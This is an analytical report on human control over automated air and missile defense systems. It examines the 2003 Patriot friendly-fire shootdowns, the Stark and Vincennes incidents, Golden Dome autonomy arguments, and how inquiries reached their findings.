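In June, Senator Gallego's office published questions for the defense secretary, including how the update would prevent friendly fire by autonomous or AI-enabled systems. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defense bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene in or end an engagement, and fail-safes that allow manual control.

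### Britain's claim about Phalanx

In 2014 the United Kingdom stated that a human authorizes weapons release even for the Phalanx gun. In manual mode, this is literally true, because an operator fires after the computer recommends it. In automatic mode, the gun fires without anyone approving the target, so the statement holds only if switching the gun to automatic counts as authorizing whatever it then shoots at.

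That use of the word is possible and resembles Galluch's idea of a conscious decision. But the American directive would classify the same gun, in the same mode, as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Two allies could therefore use Phalanx in the same way while one reported human authorization and the other reported autonomy.

The British statement would also be true if the Royal Navy always kept its guns in manual mode. That policy would be risky against a missile as close as the one the *Gravely* shot down in 2024.

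Later British wording is easier to reconcile with automatic mode. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a November 2024 British policy that requires "appropriate human oversight", and a wider position that refers to "context-appropriate human involvement". Both phrases are broad enough that a crew could satisfy them by supervising an automatic gun, so they give little indication of what the crew does.

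### Written rules and actual practice

Written rules are good evidence of who is responsible and what an institution is willing to permit. For example, the Navy requires a written order to activate doctrine, which shows that it regards activation as a serious act. Rules are much weaker evidence of how people behave under them.

For roughly 20 years before 2017, American air and missile defenses had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that nobody ever clearly defined. Hawley, drawing on experience with Patriot, found that the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used these systems. Officials could declare that they had met it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. On this view, two batteries could have the same mode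 and the same orders but very different amounts of human control.

Bode and Watts try to define what a human needs to exercise meaningful control. Operators should understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question its output and abort an attack. The second lieutenant of 2003 had formal authority to refuse a shot, but probably lacked the understanding and time to use it well.

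Bode and Watts also argue that decades of using air defenses have created an unspoken norm that a minimal human role is acceptable. "Unspoken" is too strong for the United States, whose directive has openly allowed supervised automatic defense since 2012. Bode and Watts are more persuasive when they ask states to open their operating practices to scrutiny, because the public still can't see how crews use that permission. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes similar secrecy about the senior reviews.

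The Senate committee's draft would help fill this gap. It would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. For the systems discussed here, the most useful record would be a simple log of who changed the mode, when, and on whose authority. Outsiders would still learn little if the military classified the records.

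### The argument over Golden Dome

People may not be able to keep the power to authorize shots under Golden Dome, a planned missile defense for the whole United States. In *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025), Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, argues that defending the country against hypersonic salvos and massed missile attacks leaves so little time that command systems must make decisions without human input.

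The argument is strongest for the space-based interceptors planned for Golden Dome, which would hit a missile while its engines are still burning. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to detect and track the missile, and the interceptor needs 120 seconds to reach it. That leaves 15 seconds for a decision. Later interceptions allow more time, since an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, but nobody could consider each missile separately if several hundred arrived at once.

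The 1970s Safeguard system is also a precedent, since its computer ran the battle at the edge of space once people had allowed it to start.

The first argument against Porter's position is that this precedent does not fully apply to Golden Dome, which is also supposed to stop cruise missiles. Cruise missiles fly at the same heights as airliners and friendly jets. Patriot inherited some of Safeguard's logic, which proved unreliable in that kind of airspace. A national system would have the same problem over American cities, and in peacetime almost every object it tracked would be harmless.

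False warnings are another reason for caution. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported with its highest level of confidence that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that an attack would involve so few, and ground radars detected nothing. He reported a malfunction, and the cause turned out to be sunlight reflecting off clouds. The danger that night was a nuclear counterattack, which is far worse than a wasted interceptor. But mistakenly launching many interceptors during a crisis could still alarm another nuclear power, and it would leave fewer for a real attack. In Williams' account, strategic considerations of this kind can keep engagement authority at the highest level.

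Porter is probably right that people cannot approve each shot in a massed attack, but a president or senior commander could still decide when to activate automatic fire, and operators could still halt it, as the Senate committee's draft would require. The hardest case is an attack without warning, because the system could stop missiles in their first three minutes only if someone had already activated it. Leaving it active all year would give the best protection against surprise, but it would mean trusting the computer to recognize every space launch and missile test.

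The existing directive may not exempt Golden Dome from senior review. The exemption covers "local defense", and a shield for a whole country is hard to describe as local, even though the 2023 text allows networked defense of installations. Without the exemption, Golden Dome's automatic mode would need approval from the three senior officials, unless the deputy secretary of defense waived the requirement because of urgent military need.

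## Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the inquiries into them

The 2003 invasion of Iraq showed how Patriot's modes and rules could fail in combat. Within eleven days, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three people, and a U.S. F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery. British and American investigators examined these events, so the public knows more about them than about most air defense engagements.

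According to the public summary of a Defense Science Board report (2005), Patriot's role in the campaign was to stop ballistic missiles, though its crews could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles. Shooting at aircraft was not part of the batteries' job, and in both shootdowns the system was responding to a missile that did not exist. The crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection, with eight clear successes and one probable one.

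### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The most detailed public account of its loss is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of a Royal Air Force inquiry. It gives the time as 23:48 on March 22, or 2:48 a.m. on March 23 in Kuwait, which explains why sources disagree about the date.

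The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. An IFF query got no response. The crew fired, and the interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet (5.5 km), killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

The pilot had just begun to descend toward the base. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems* (McCarthy, 2013) describes the maneuver as a combat landing, in which an aircraft stays high until it is near the runway and then dives. This path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the British board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

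The lack of an IFF reply left the Tornado unidentified and also counted as one of the signs of an anti-radiation missile. The board concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the classification as a missile and the shot. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during its mission. The most likely cause of the missing replies was a failed power supply, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. A missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault, but McCarthy points out that it may never have checked this one.

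The battery also had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board listed this as a contributory factor, but the Tornado could not have answered a Mode 1 query anyway if the power failure had disabled its IFF in every mode.

The crew's communications equipment was still in transit, so they had only a radio relay through a neighboring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly. McCarthy doubts the relay was fast enough to check a track during the engagement. But battalion headquarters could have used the relay earlier to send tighter missile criteria, which the crew could have entered by hand.

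The crew had about one minute to decide, much longer than the 14 seconds in the earlier example of a fast missile, but it had been trained to engage early. The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting looked dangerous, though, because the crew believed a missile was heading for its own radar. Turning the radar off might have protected the battery from a real anti-radiation missile, but the crew would have been unable to detect any ballistic missile heading for the troops it was guarding.

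### Whether the crew or the computer fired

Sources disagree about whether Patriot engaged the Tornado automatically. The Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile. It also describes a human decision when it discusses how long the crew had to decide and what would have happened if the crew had "delayed firing". *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)*, a U.S. military news story, reports that American investigators concluded that the crew fired in line with its procedures and rules of engagement, and found no negligence. FlightGlobal also wrote that the battery's operators shot the aircraft down, and Scharre attributes the decision to the 22-year-old second lieutenant.

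The evidence for automatic fire is weaker. Bertuccelli's MIT slides include the note "Shoot-downs believed to be in this mode" beside a description of automatic mode, but give no source. The slides are dated May 13, 2004, the day before the British and American findings became public, so Bertuccelli probably had not seen either.

The Defense Science Board was describing the whole campaign when it called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic". In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley writes that after the Tornado's loss, commanders found a way for the system to "remain in automatic engagement mode" without firing. "Remain" suggests that batteries were already using this mode, but Hawley does not specify which mode was in use when the Tornado was shot down.

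These accounts are compatible if the battery was in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles. The computer had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so the crew would still have had to authorize the shot. No public source confirms this configuration. The battery may instead have been in automatic mode for every threat, and investigators may have described the crew's failure to stop the launch as a decision to fire. That would be an odd description, though, and both governments had access to people who were there.

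The evidence therefore best supports the reading that the crew decided to fire. The British summary's phrase "operating autonomously" refers to the battery's isolation from headquarters, but it may have led readers to think the system fired on its own.

If the crew did decide to fire, having a human in the loop did not prevent the Tornado shootdown, because almost everything the operators knew about the track came from the computer that had misclassified it.

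### The F-16

According to Bertuccelli, a Patriot radar illuminated an F-16 on March 25, and the pilot fired a missile to destroy the radar. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system.

Like the crew that shot down the Tornado, the pilot faced an apparent threat and had little time to identify it. IFF, which a battery uses to query aircraft, does not ordinarily let a pilot query the battery.

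Sources count the F-16 incident differently. In April 2003, CBS News described the loss of the F/A-18 as the third known time that a Patriot had failed to distinguish friend from enemy, a count that presumably includes the F-16 incident. The Defense Science Board also counted three friendly-fire incidents, but described this one as an aircraft firing on a battery. Hawley counts only the two cases in which Patriot fired. Public accounts don't give the battery's mode or state whether its computer had classified the F-16 as a target, so the case is weak evidence about automation.

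### The F/A-18 and the order to bring launchers to ready

The F/A-18 case is the clearest example of mode confusion in Patriot's public record. On April 2, Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18C over Iraq. The Patriot batteries' launchers were on standby, as commanders had ordered after the Tornado's loss, but the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

Hawley gives this sequence:

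1. The system reported a ballistic missile. The track was false, and investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference with the radar.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
3. The batteries' computers already had a qualifying target and needed no further permission, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor, a PAC-3, switched on its own seeker as it approached the place where the missile should have been. It found White's aircraft instead and destroyed it, killing White.

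Standby was supposed to guarantee a human decision before any launch. Nothing launched until a person gave an order, but the director wanted only to prepare for an engagement and did not realize that the order would fire a missile. An analyst who recorded only that a human had acted before the launch might conclude that a human was in the loop.

The commanders understandably kept automatic mode, because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to respond. But keeping the launchers on standby slowed the response anyway, since someone had to notice the threat and order the launchers to ready. Semi-automatic mode might not have been much slower, and everyone would have known which action fired the missile.

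Central Command's published summary describes the order differently. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries reported an incoming missile, and the command center staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile". The center then ordered the battery under threat to "launch status". If the staff already meant to fire, an operator in semi-automatic mode would probably have fired too, so the mode mattered less.

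Hawley's account of what the director intended is more convincing. He led a U.S. Army Research Laboratory team that read documents from the boards of inquiry, and he spoke to the officer who led the Army's inquiry. According to Hawley, an Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the engagement after launch. If the director had deliberately ordered a shot at a false target, the board would more likely have criticized the order itself. However, Hawley published this account 14 years after the event, and the board's full report is not public.

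Hawley considered the proposed reprimand an example of hindsight bias. The board had decided that there was enough evidence to abort the engagement while the interceptor was in flight. In Hawley's view, the crews had done what they were trained to do, and they may never have known for certain that they had fired at an aircraft. To abort, the director would have had to recognize within seconds that the interceptor had been launched by mistake and that the missile on the screen was not real.

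Investigators have also described the computer's mistake in two ways. The Defense Science Board and Hawley, in his 2007 review for the Army Research Laboratory, both wrote that the system classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's 2017 account, the aircraft happened to be near a false track. The later account explains more, including how a weapon fired at a ballistic missile could hit a jet, but Hawley does not explain why he changed his description.

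Better IFF could have helped if the computer had been tracking the jet, but a false track corresponds to no aircraft, so there would have been no transponder to answer a query.

Press accounts differ on smaller points. CBS News first reported that White was on a bombing run near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad, but NBC News, reporting after the inquiry, wrote that White was flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Central Command released its findings only in December 2004. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the inquiry took more than 20 months, partly because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings.

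### How the inquiries reached their conclusions

| Inquiry | What it examined | Evidence it used | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| British board (Ministry of Defence) | The Tornado | Wreckage, flight data recorder and witnesses from both countries | Does not name Patriot's engagement mode |
| American boards of inquiry | The Tornado and the F/A-18 | Military records and witnesses | Published findings are brief, and the full reports are classified |
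| Defense Science Board | Patriot's performance in the whole campaign | Briefings from the services, contractors and analysts | Does not analyze each event in detail |
| Army Research Laboratory (Hawley) | Why crews and the Army were unprepared | Inquiry documents, interviews and observation of training | Led by someone who had already warned of the problem |
| MIT accident analysis (McCarthy) | The Tornado, from the crew up to the combined headquarters | Mainly the British and Defense Science Board reports | No new evidence |

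The British board had the best evidence of how a single shootdown happened. It worked in parallel with U.S. Army investigators, who shared information openly, and it could compare witnesses' memories with the aircraft's recorded data. It named eight contributory factors but did not rank them. Four concerned Patriot's missile classification criteria, rules of engagement, training and isolation from headquarters. The others were the battery's IFF procedures, the Tornado's IFF, the routing of aircraft and misleading instructions to aircrews about flying without IFF.

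The public and classified American findings differ in tone. Central Command announced that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures and was not negligent. But in passages Hawley quotes from the classified reports, the boards criticized training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment. The Army's board called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Both judgments can be true, because a crew can follow bad procedures correctly and still kill someone. In that case, punishing the crew does little to prevent the next accident.

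The Defense Science Board's task force, which worked from August 2003 to June 2004, looked for problems common to all three incidents. It found that Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", that air defense systems shared too little information, and that Patriot's automation suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft. The task force called Patriot's missile defense "a substantial success" and acknowledged that it often lacked the data to establish exact causes. Some of its briefings came from the Army office responsible for Patriot and from Raytheon, the manufacturer. Both had reason to defend the system, but the summary's criticisms are blunt, which suggests that they did not control its conclusions.

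Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory studied why such accidents had become likely. The commander of the Army's air defense center had complained of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The team traced the problem to designers who had automated tasks without working out what operators would still have to do, and to an organization that trusted the resulting system. This explains why both crews accepted false missile tracks, but the team deliberately did not reconstruct either event step by step.

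Hawley was also assessing a danger he had warned about in 1992. A member of the Army's investigating team told him that his paper from that year "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF" (Operation Iraqi Freedom). The paper correctly identified the kinds of error that occurred. It is weaker evidence that the shootdowns were inevitable, and Hawley concedes that his field is poor at predicting how often or when such errors will happen.

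McCarthy used a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, which treats an accident as a failure of control across an organization rather than a chain of component failures. The analyst starts with the constraints that should have prevented the accident, such as "friendly aircraft must be properly identified", and identifies who at each level of command was supposed to enforce them. The battalion had let the battery operate with Mode 4 as its only means of identification. Air commanders had written approach procedures for Ali Al Salem without allowing for the Patriot batteries nearby. The method shows how several reasonable decisions could together create a danger. But McCarthy often had to guess what people believed at the time, because the published reports did not record it.

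None of the five inquiries published a log of the modes in use. The British summary on the Tornado shootdown omits the engagement mode, which writers have argued about since.

### What an 18 percent fratricide rate means

Hawley's 2007 review gives Patriot's fratricide rate in the campaign as 18 percent. U.S. units carried out 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The rate is therefore the share of engagements that were against friendly aircraft, not the share of detected friendly aircraft that Patriot fired at.

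The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights. Two losses in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500, or about 0.005 percent.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When Patriot fired, how often did it destroy a friendly aircraft? | 2 of 11 engagements | 18% |
| How often did Patriot shoot down a coalition flight? | 2 of about 41,000 flights | 0.005% |

The 18 percent figure depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq launched. With the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2 percent if Patriot had engaged 90 ballistic missiles and 100 percent if Iraq had launched none, even though the system would have been equally dangerous to friendly aircraft.

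The lower figure is also flawed, because many flights never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several. The board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. With so many friendly aircraft to observe and so few real targets, even a very reliable system will identify some false targets, and they will be a noticeable share of the total. Iron Dome also identified false targets when its radar was too sensitive.

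Eleven engagements are also too few for a precise estimate. If each engagement had the same independent chance of hitting a friendly aircraft, a 95 percent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2 to 52 percent. The actual uncertainty is greater, because the chance was unlikely to be the same each time. The two shootdowns happened in different ways, and commanders changed the launcher procedure between them.

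The number cannot show whether automatic mode was more dangerous than semi-automatic mode, because none of the inquiries made public how many of the nine successful engagements used each mode. The best-supported account is that one shootdown followed a crew's decision and the other followed an automatic launch.

Two cases are still enough to show that these failures can happen in combat and how they happen, but they may be only part of the problem. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had accompanied a Patriot battery during the war, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. The 18 percent would not include misclassifications that crews caught in time.

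UPI (2003) described an earlier exercise that simulated jamming of both IFF and radio. When friendly fighters strayed into zones reserved for missiles, Patriot batteries "fired on" them 50 percent of the time. With IFF restored, the rate fell to 6 percent. These percentages apply only to aircraft in the wrong place, and UPI did not give the number of aircraft, but the drop suggests how much Patriot's safety depended on IFF. The Defense Science Board said it was "puzzled" that many exercises had revealed Mode 4's poor performance without leading to a lasting fix.

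### The remedies and their limits

The inquiries recommended changes to aircraft, airspace, training and Patriot itself. The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the British findings asked for an IFF check with a control authority after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, better links between air defense systems, and more control for Patriot's operators.

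| Change | Would it have saved the Tornado? | Would it have saved the F/A-18? |
|---|---|---|
| A warning of every IFF failure | Probably, if the crew had then followed the procedure for a failed IFF | No, if the track was false |
| Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Probably | No, the computer reported a ballistic missile |
| Better links to other sensors | Probably | Perhaps, if another radar showed no missile |
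| Semi-automatic mode for ballistic missiles | No | Perhaps, but an operator might have approved the shot |
| A clear display of each battery's mode at battalion headquarters | No | Probably, if the director had looked at it |

Changing the operating mode would have helped only in the F/A-18 case, and even there a hurried operator could have approved the same false track. Better links between sensors are the most promising single remedy because they could have given people in both cases a reason to doubt the computer, but they are also among the hardest to provide. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and that the American military was a long way from sharing data as easily as people assumed.

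Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system is not always right, adding oversight of firing decisions, and building situations like those of 2003 into its training. Trainees now learn how to question the system's classification of a track. But the Army had not substantially lengthened training by 2017, and routine personnel moves still took operators out of their jobs before they became experts. During tests of new Patriot software, errors like those of 2003 continued to occur, especially when events departed from the script.

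The recommendation to give operators more control also has a limit, which the Defense Science Board partly recognized. The board thought heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic protocol, and it expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time. A crew would then have to leave some tracks largely to the computer while examining others closely. Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise automation in this way, however the rules define their role, and calls it in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation".

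Hawley does not conclude that the Army should give up automatic mode. Operators who distrust the computer too much could fail to stop a saturation attack. He proposes that crews learn when to trust the system through long practice with difficult cases, and that designers test the division of work with real operators while they can still change it. The Army usually left such testing until a system was nearly finished, when there was too little time or money for a redesign.

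This advice is sensible but expensive to follow, and its benefits are hard to demonstrate because a crew might train for years without meeting a case like the Tornado's, and nobody can count the accidents that better training prevented. Hawley has stronger evidence that the old approach failed than that the new one would work, since the Army had not fully tried the new approach when he wrote.

### Kuwait and Bahrain, March 2026

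U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that "Kuwaiti air defenses" mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during the war with Iran. The incident occurred at 11:03 p.m. Eastern time on March 1, shortly after 7 a.m. on March 2 in Kuwait, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the mistake. Some commentators quickly blamed Patriot.

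The statement does not name the weapon, and "air defenses" can include fighters as well as ground-based missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported, citing unnamed sources, that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was the main suspect and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 had fired three missiles, one at each aircraft, but could not confirm it.

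New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (March 5, 2026) still said the "general consensus" pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot, but did not identify anyone who held this view. The reports pointing to a Kuwaiti fighter are better supported, though they too rest on anonymous sources and early information.

Later accounts have not settled the matter. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service listed the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. A December 6 Associated Press story, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026), still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses without naming a weapon. It also reported that the Pentagon would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", so anyone looking for official findings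 may need to search for both terms.

No inquiry findings on the F-15Es appear to be public. If a Kuwaiti fighter shot them down, Patriot's operating mode was irrelevant. If a Patriot battery did, nobody has disclosed whether it was in semi-automatic or automatic mode.

The Patriot explosion in Bahrain on March 9, 2026, is no better as evidence about operating modes, because no inquiry findings or engagement mode appear to be public for it either.

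## Shipboard failures under automatic and manual settings

Like the Patriot batteries of 2003, warships have fired at targets that posed no threat, and at least one failed to fire at real missiles. Five cases involving Aegis or Phalanx cover a wider range of settings than the Patriot cases.

| Ship and date | Setting | What people did | What the machine did | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
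| *Stark*, May 1987 | Phalanx in standby | Never switched the gun to a firing mode | Did not engage | The crew could have defended the ship |
| *Vincennes*, July 1988 | Aegis setting not public | The captain ordered the shot and turned the firing key | Recorded a climbing airliner, then launched two missiles on command | Mistakes, but no negligence |
| *Jarrett*, February 1991 | Phalanx in automatic target acquisition | Left the gun in automatic near a friendly ship | Fired at chaff and hit the *Missouri* | Published accounts are brief and assign no blame |
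| *Yugiri*, June 1996 | Phalanx mode not stated | Engaged while a crewed aircraft was towing the target | Hit the aircraft | Human error |
| *Gettysburg*, December 2024 | Aegis setting not named in press accounts | The captain ordered the shots | Showed friendly jets as "unknown", then launched two missiles | The captain's decision was wrong, and others could have prevented it |

### The *Stark*: a gun in standby

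On the evening of May 17, 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet antiship missiles at the U.S. frigate *Stark*, which was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, and the U.S. Navy (2018) released a redacted copy of the report.

The crew had known about the fighter for almost an hour. At 9:03 p.m., when the fighter was 43 nautical miles away, a sailor asked permission to send it the standard radio warning. The tactical action officer replied, "No, wait." Two minutes later the fighter turned toward the ship, and nobody in the combat information center noticed. The fighter fired at about 9:07 and again at 9:08, and the first missile hit at 9:09.

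Phalanx stayed in standby throughout. Nobody switched it to "AAW Manual" (AAW is antiair warfare), presumably the manual mode described earlier. The sailor assigned to the gun had gone to the toilet at about 8:50 without telling the officer in charge and had not come back.

Automatic mode might not have saved the ship. Its Phalanx gun had an intermittent fault, which investigators traced to a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it since March 22, although the maintenance schedule called for regular test firings. The missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, and frigates of this class carry their only Phalanx at the stern, above the helicopter hangar. The superstructure may have blocked the gun's line of sight, and the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire.

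Sharp nevertheless concluded that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Besides Phalanx, that system included antiaircraft missiles, a 76 mm gun and chaff, none of which the crew used. Investigators accused the captain of "laxness", and the Navy let him and another officer resign without courts-martial.

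The settings were low because the watch did not expect an attack. Briefers had told the crew that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger. The tactical action officer gave little weight to that danger and assumed the fighter would fly past. The captain also believed the ship was at a higher state of readiness than the watch officers did. This resembles mode confusion, except that the mistake concerned the whole ship rather than one weapon.

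A House of Representatives committee also investigated. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* considers the Navy's inquiry more authoritative because it cross-examined everyone involved, whereas the committee interviewed only enlisted sailors. On their lawyers' advice, the officers under investigation had declined to speak to the committee's staff.

### The *Vincennes*: correct data and a wrong decision

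After the attack on the *Stark*, the United States revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains in the Gulf did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Fourteen months later, on July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. Investigators listed the attack on the *Stark*, which had met too little resistance, among the reasons for the captain's decision to fire.

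The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) is unusually detailed because the Aegis system recorded its tracks and many of the operators' button presses. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could therefore compare what people remembered with the data the system held at the time.

The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. An operator labeled the track "unknown-assumed enemy". Soon afterward, the sailor supervising identification reported an IFF reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was replying in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use, and Aegis recorded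 no other reply from it.

The false reply probably came from a military aircraft parked at the airport. The supervisor was using a separate IFF display that accepted replies only from a chosen area, which did not move with the selected track. The area stayed near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that morning also carried signals unusually far. After the false reply, most of the air defense team believed they were tracking an F-14.

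Some operators then came to believe the aircraft was diving at them. The inquiry's timeline shows how far their memories differed from the tapes.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude Aegis recorded | Altitude an operator remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |

Fogarty traced one operator's figure of 7,800 feet to a reading from 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea. The operator had misremembered the reading as coming before the hit. That does not explain the spoken reports of a descent before the launch, which Fogarty attributed partly to stress. Navy doctors who advised the inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already expect. An operator may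 also have read out decreasing distances, and others may have mistaken them for altitudes.

Not everyone made the mistake. One officer on the *Vincennes* jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning the track might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgment. Two sailors on the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, recalled identifying the track as an airliner. The captain of the *Sides* judged that it was not a threat, partly because it was not heading for the *Sides*.

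The crew's recent experience may have misled them. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. Airliners were far more common than those figures suggest, with at least 1,775 commercial flights passing through one regional control center in a single week that July. Crews seldom challenged airliners because most were easy to recognize, unlike one climbing out of a military airfield during a battle.

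The captain chose not to fire when the aircraft reached 20 nautical miles, the distance at which the ship had announced it would shoot. The captain turned the firing key when the aircraft was about 10 nautical miles away. Another sailor confirmed the order aloud and pressed the "firing authorize" button. The public report does not confirm Singer's claim that the ship was in Semi-Automatic mode, but the spoken orders and button presses are consistent with a human in the loop and make Auto-Special unlikely.

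Neither of the ship's Phalanx guns fired. One was out of order. The other was in automatic mode ("AAW AUTO") but could not fire because "hold fire" was on, much like the Patriot batteries of 2003 whose launchers were on standby.

Fogarty found no negligence. The senior officers who reviewed his report accepted that conclusion about the captain but disagreed about how much the false claim that the aircraft was descending had mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal, and censured the officer who had not checked a screen directly in front of him before passing the claim to the captain. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The defense secretary sided with Crowe and ordered the censure withdrawn.

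The timing gives some support to Crist's view. The captain already believed the aircraft was an F-14 when he held fire at 20 nautical miles, and he decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. But by then the aircraft was also much closer and he was running out of time to intercept it, so the timing does not show how much the reported descent influenced his decision.

### Would more automation have saved Flight 655?

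Fogarty wrote that if the captain had relied only on the data in the Aegis computer, the ship "might not have engaged". Advocates of automation have a good case here, because the crew expected an attack and mistook a climb for a dive, and a computer would not have made that mistake for that reason. Scharre describes the broader argument that machines could make war more humane because they never tire or get angry.

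Whether automatic fire would have spared the airliner depends on the criteria set in the computer. The invented doctrine statement described earlier, for sea-skimming missiles, would not have matched Flight 655, but this crew was worried about fighters. Suppose the captain had activated an Auto-Special statement for fighters, with the following invented conditions.

| Condition | Flight 655 at 10 nautical miles |
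|---|---|
| Not identified as friendly or civilian | Met: the crew had labeled it an enemy |
| Below 25,000 feet | Met, at 12,950 feet |
| Faster than 300 knots | Met, at 385 knots |
| Heading for the ship | Met |
| Descending | Not met: it was climbing |

The airliner is safe only because a target must be descending. A captain might well leave that condition out because, as Crowe said, an attacker could stay high until the last few miles. The altitude limit is realistic. After the accident, Fogarty proposed telling Iran that American forces would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet.

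The main reply to the argument for automation is that the computer would have used the same doubtful identification. A person assigned the "unknown-assumed enemy" label, and according to Crist, someone also entered the aircraft into the system as an F-14. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. He thought that even without the F-14 label, the captain would have had to treat the track as a possible enemy.

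Other information would not have helped the computer much. The flight left 27 minutes late, so a check against the timetable would have needed a wide margin. It was inside its air corridor, but corridors covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters, and military aircraft sometimes used them.

This answer is incomplete, because the computer had better IFF data than the crew. It had linked only the civilian reply to the airliner, not the false military one. A doctrine statement that tested the recorded IFF mode and ignored labels typed in by operators might have prevented the system from firing. But it would also have prevented the system from firing on any Iranian fighter that replied in Mode III, as some did.

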